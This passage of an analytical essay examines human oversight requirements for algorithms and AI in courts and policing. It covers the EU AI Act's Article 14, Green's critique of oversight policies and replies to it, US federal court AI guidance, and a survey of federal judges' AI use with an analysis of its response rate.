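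The awareness duty may be hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act for putting the duty mainly on developers, although a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. Developers can't control parts of that setting, such as how many cases a judge has to decide. However, a separate article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

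A regulator could plant errors in citations and see whether the human reviewer catches them. This test is much harder when nobody knows the right answer, as with a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime.

### The two-person rule

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act also requires the system's logs to identify those people, so an inspector could find out if a check was skipped.

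No one could tell from the logs that a check was nominal. Both officers may look at the same two photographs that the system has already presented as a match. Article 14 does not require either of them to look for other evidence, such as where the suspect was that day. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study in which police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. Two officers with that much confidence in the system would probably confirm many of the same false matches.

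EU or national law can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Police can arrest someone because of a false match, so the waiver may remove the second check where an error does the most harm.

### Green's argument against human oversight policies

Green's main target is the assumption behind such rules. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on governments' use of algorithms, including tools that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. His case against them has five steps:

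1. Policymakers doubt that an algorithm is accurate, fair or flexible enough to decide alone, so they require a person to oversee its decisions.
2. People cannot do this reliably. They follow wrong advice and override right advice, and neither training nor explanations solve the problem.
3. The requirement therefore leaves the algorithm's faults in place.
4. It nevertheless reassures policymakers and the public, so agencies adopt algorithms they should have repaired or rejected.
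5. When a decision goes wrong, the agency's leaders and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

Policies against "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to criticize, because an agency may be able to satisfy the wording by having an official sign each decision. The best-known such policy is in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Many of these laws also let people ask for a human review after an automated decision goes against them, but the person harmed then has to start the correction herself, as in *Shahid*.

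The policies that ask for "meaningful" involvement are meant to prevent this, but Green found that none of them defined "meaningful". Some guidance treats frequent agreement with the algorithm as a warning sign, but an overseer could avoid that sign by rejecting good advice.

For the second step, Green relies on both research into automation bias and evidence from US courts. Judges in several places often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and so detained more people. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. The judges' discretion did not correct the algorithms' faults, even though they were not deferring to them.

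Green's example for the fourth step is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge "would have imposed the same sentence regardless". Green answered that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and that if the score may change one, the court should have examined whether it was accurate enough.

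After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who has admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time.

Green wants an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public approval. He does not propose abandoning human review.

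### Replies to Green

The third step is too strong as a general claim, because an unreliable check can still catch some errors. Suppose officials working alone decide 6% of cases wrongly, while an algorithm alone would get 10% wrong. An overseer who catches 30% of the algorithm's errors, and adds none of her own, is useful because she lowers its error rate to 7%. But if the agency adopted the algorithm only because she would be checking it, more people now get a wrong decision than before. She would have to catch more than 40% of the algorithm's errors for the change to reduce wrong decisions.

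The argument therefore depends heavily on its fourth step, that the promise of oversight leads agencies to adopt tools they would otherwise refuse. Green's examples show officials and judges defending algorithms by pointing to human discretion, but they don't show that those officials and judges would have given up the algorithms without it.

Green also argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. This is plausible for predictions about a defendant's future, but false for most citations. Looking up a cited case is easier than finding a suitable one, and the special master in *Lacey* exposed two false citations in an afternoon. The overseers in the court cases could have caught the invented citations but did not look them up, and a better procedure can change that.

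The argument about blame applies to some overseers more than others. An intern or junior auditor rarely chooses the tools or the deadline, but a judge controls how her staff check a draft. Holding her responsible for a false citation is therefore much fairer than blaming a police officer for the facial recognition system his chief bought.

Green's alternative also faces a practical objection, because approval in advance cannot cover a tool the agency doesn't know about, as with the intern's use of ChatGPT in *CorMedix*.

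In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept much of Green's criticism. They write that overseers easily miss errors, that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible, and that bad arrangements give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They respond that organizations have to design oversight deliberately. Someone must be explicitly responsible for it and have enough time, the knowledge to recognize a problem and the power to act. The errors must also be detectable. They would judge the arrangement by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, not by whether a person was present.

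They also divide oversight into at least three layers. In a court, real-time oversight would be a clerk checking the citations in one draft. Systemic oversight would be someone examining many finished orders to find out which errors clerks tend to miss, then changing the tool or the procedure. Compliance oversight would be enforcing the court's own rules. Most policies on AI in courts concern only real-time oversight.

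The two outer layers resemble what Green calls institutional oversight, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. But Gaube and colleagues base their framework on existing research, and their paper does not test it. A court that adopted all three layers would still have to measure whether fewer false statements appeared in its orders.

### The US federal courts' interim guidance

On 31 July 2025, eight days after Judges Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings, the US federal courts sent all judges and staff interim guidance on AI, written by a task force of judges, court managers, technologists and chambers staff. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described the guidance to the Senate Judiciary Committee that October.

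The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial work, such as deciding cases, to AI, and advises extreme caution on novel legal questions. It encourages courts to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use approved tools. It also recommends that users review and independently verify everything an AI tool produces, and notes that judges are accountable for work done with AI.

If staff followed this advice, it would prevent all three kinds of failure, because somebody would have to check independently, and a quick read or a second question to the same chatbot would hardly count. But the Administrative Office calls the contents "suggestions", and its description includes no requirement to record who checked what. A judge who receives a draft therefore can't tell from the guidance alone whether anybody has followed it. Wingate's later rule that staff must print every cited case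 is narrower, but it gives him printed pages he can count.

The guidance is weaker still on disclosure. It recommends that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom, in light of confidentiality, local rules and other duties. That may be sensible for a published order, because a note saying "prepared with AI" would not tell the parties whether anyone had checked the order. Inside chambers, there is much less reason to leave disclosure optional. A clerk who tells the judge which passages came from a chatbot reveals nothing confidential and shows the judge where to start checking.

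The courts issued the guidance as a temporary measure while the task force worked on permanent policy. In the survey of judges that December, one respondent was still banning generative AI until "clear directions" arrived from the Administrative Office.

In a separate project to write formal rules for litigation, the courts published a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence for comment in August 2025. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that efforts to write AI rules have met objections about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI, and that officials are close to shelving the project.

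California's state courts took a firmer approach. *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work* (Hill, 2025) presents a rule requiring every court that does not prohibit generative AI to adopt a policy on it. The rule covers staff in all their work, but judges only outside their role of deciding cases. A separate standard deals with judges' use of AI, so the binding rule does not apply to a judge who puts a chatbot's citations into her own ruling.

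### A random-sample survey of federal judges

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of how federal judges and their staff use AI. The researchers drew a random sample of 502 from 1,738 judges, keeping the same proportions of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of the 502, 112 replied in December 2025.

Just over 60% of the judges surveyed had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Fewer may think of themselves as AI users, because 51% said in answer to a later question that they did not use AI in their work. Some may not have counted occasional use, or the AI built into legal databases.

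The most common use of AI was legal research, which 30% of judges reported. Only 1.8% said they used it to draft orders or other documents filed in cases, according to LawNext. An order that a person writes can still contain AI errors, such as a false case found during research.

Judges also answered for their staff, whose habits they may not know. LawNext quotes one judge whose clerk, out of curiosity, had asked an AI tool to write a memo she had already finished herself. Ten of the eleven cases cited in the AI's version were fake.

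| Judge's policy on AI use by people in chambers | Judges | Share of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 8 | 7.4% |
| Permitted | 28 | 25.9% |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 19 | 17.6% |
| Formally prohibited | 22 | 20.4% |
| No official policy | 26 | 24.1% |
| Nobody works in chambers | 5 | 4.6% |

These labels are a poor guide to what staff may do. One judge who formally prohibits AI lets clerks use it for research on Westlaw, while another with no official policy bars staff from drafting court documents with it. A judge who permits and encourages AI forbids using it to generate the content of orders and opinions.

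About 61% of judges said that the court administration had offered them no training or that they weren't sure whether it had. Only 16.7% of district judges, who run most federal trials, had attended any.

### What a 22.3% response rate allows

In Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), Linna, one of the researchers, says that a random sample provides "a good foundation for extrapolating our findings" to all federal judges, subject to the usual limits of surveys. Those limits are large here because only 112 of the 502 randomly selected judges chose to answer.

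Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points. That covers random sampling error, but not differences between judges who replied and those who didn't. Judges enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to answer, or judges who use AI may have preferred not to disclose it. The researchers say they cannot tell how much such biases affected the results.

Sixty-nine respondents had used AI, but 390 of the 502 judges did not reply, so the overall share depends heavily on them. It could range from 14%, if none of them had used AI, to 91%, if all of them had, though neither extreme is likely. A majority of the 502 would have used AI if about 47% of those who did not reply had, which is quite possible, but the survey cannot confirm it. If the judges who did not reply used AI at half the respondents' rate, the overall share would be about 38%.

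Differences in response rate between types of judge matter less. Bankruptcy judges were the most likely to reply and used AI more often than district judges, but adjusting for the actual mix of judges changes the two main figures by less than two points. Only six appeal judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about appeal courts.

We can safely conclude that dozens of federal judges have used AI in their work and that their policies vary widely. Most judges probably did not use AI every week. For most to have done so, about 58% of the judges who did not reply would have to be weekly or daily users, compared with 22% of those who replied.

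The survey asked judges whether their staff may use AI, but not how anyone checks the results. Several judges volunteered that staff must verify everything independently, and one wrote that citing a hallucinated case is a "terminable offense". For each judge's most recent order, a follow-up survey could ask who opened the cited cases before she signed it, and whether that person left any record of doing so.
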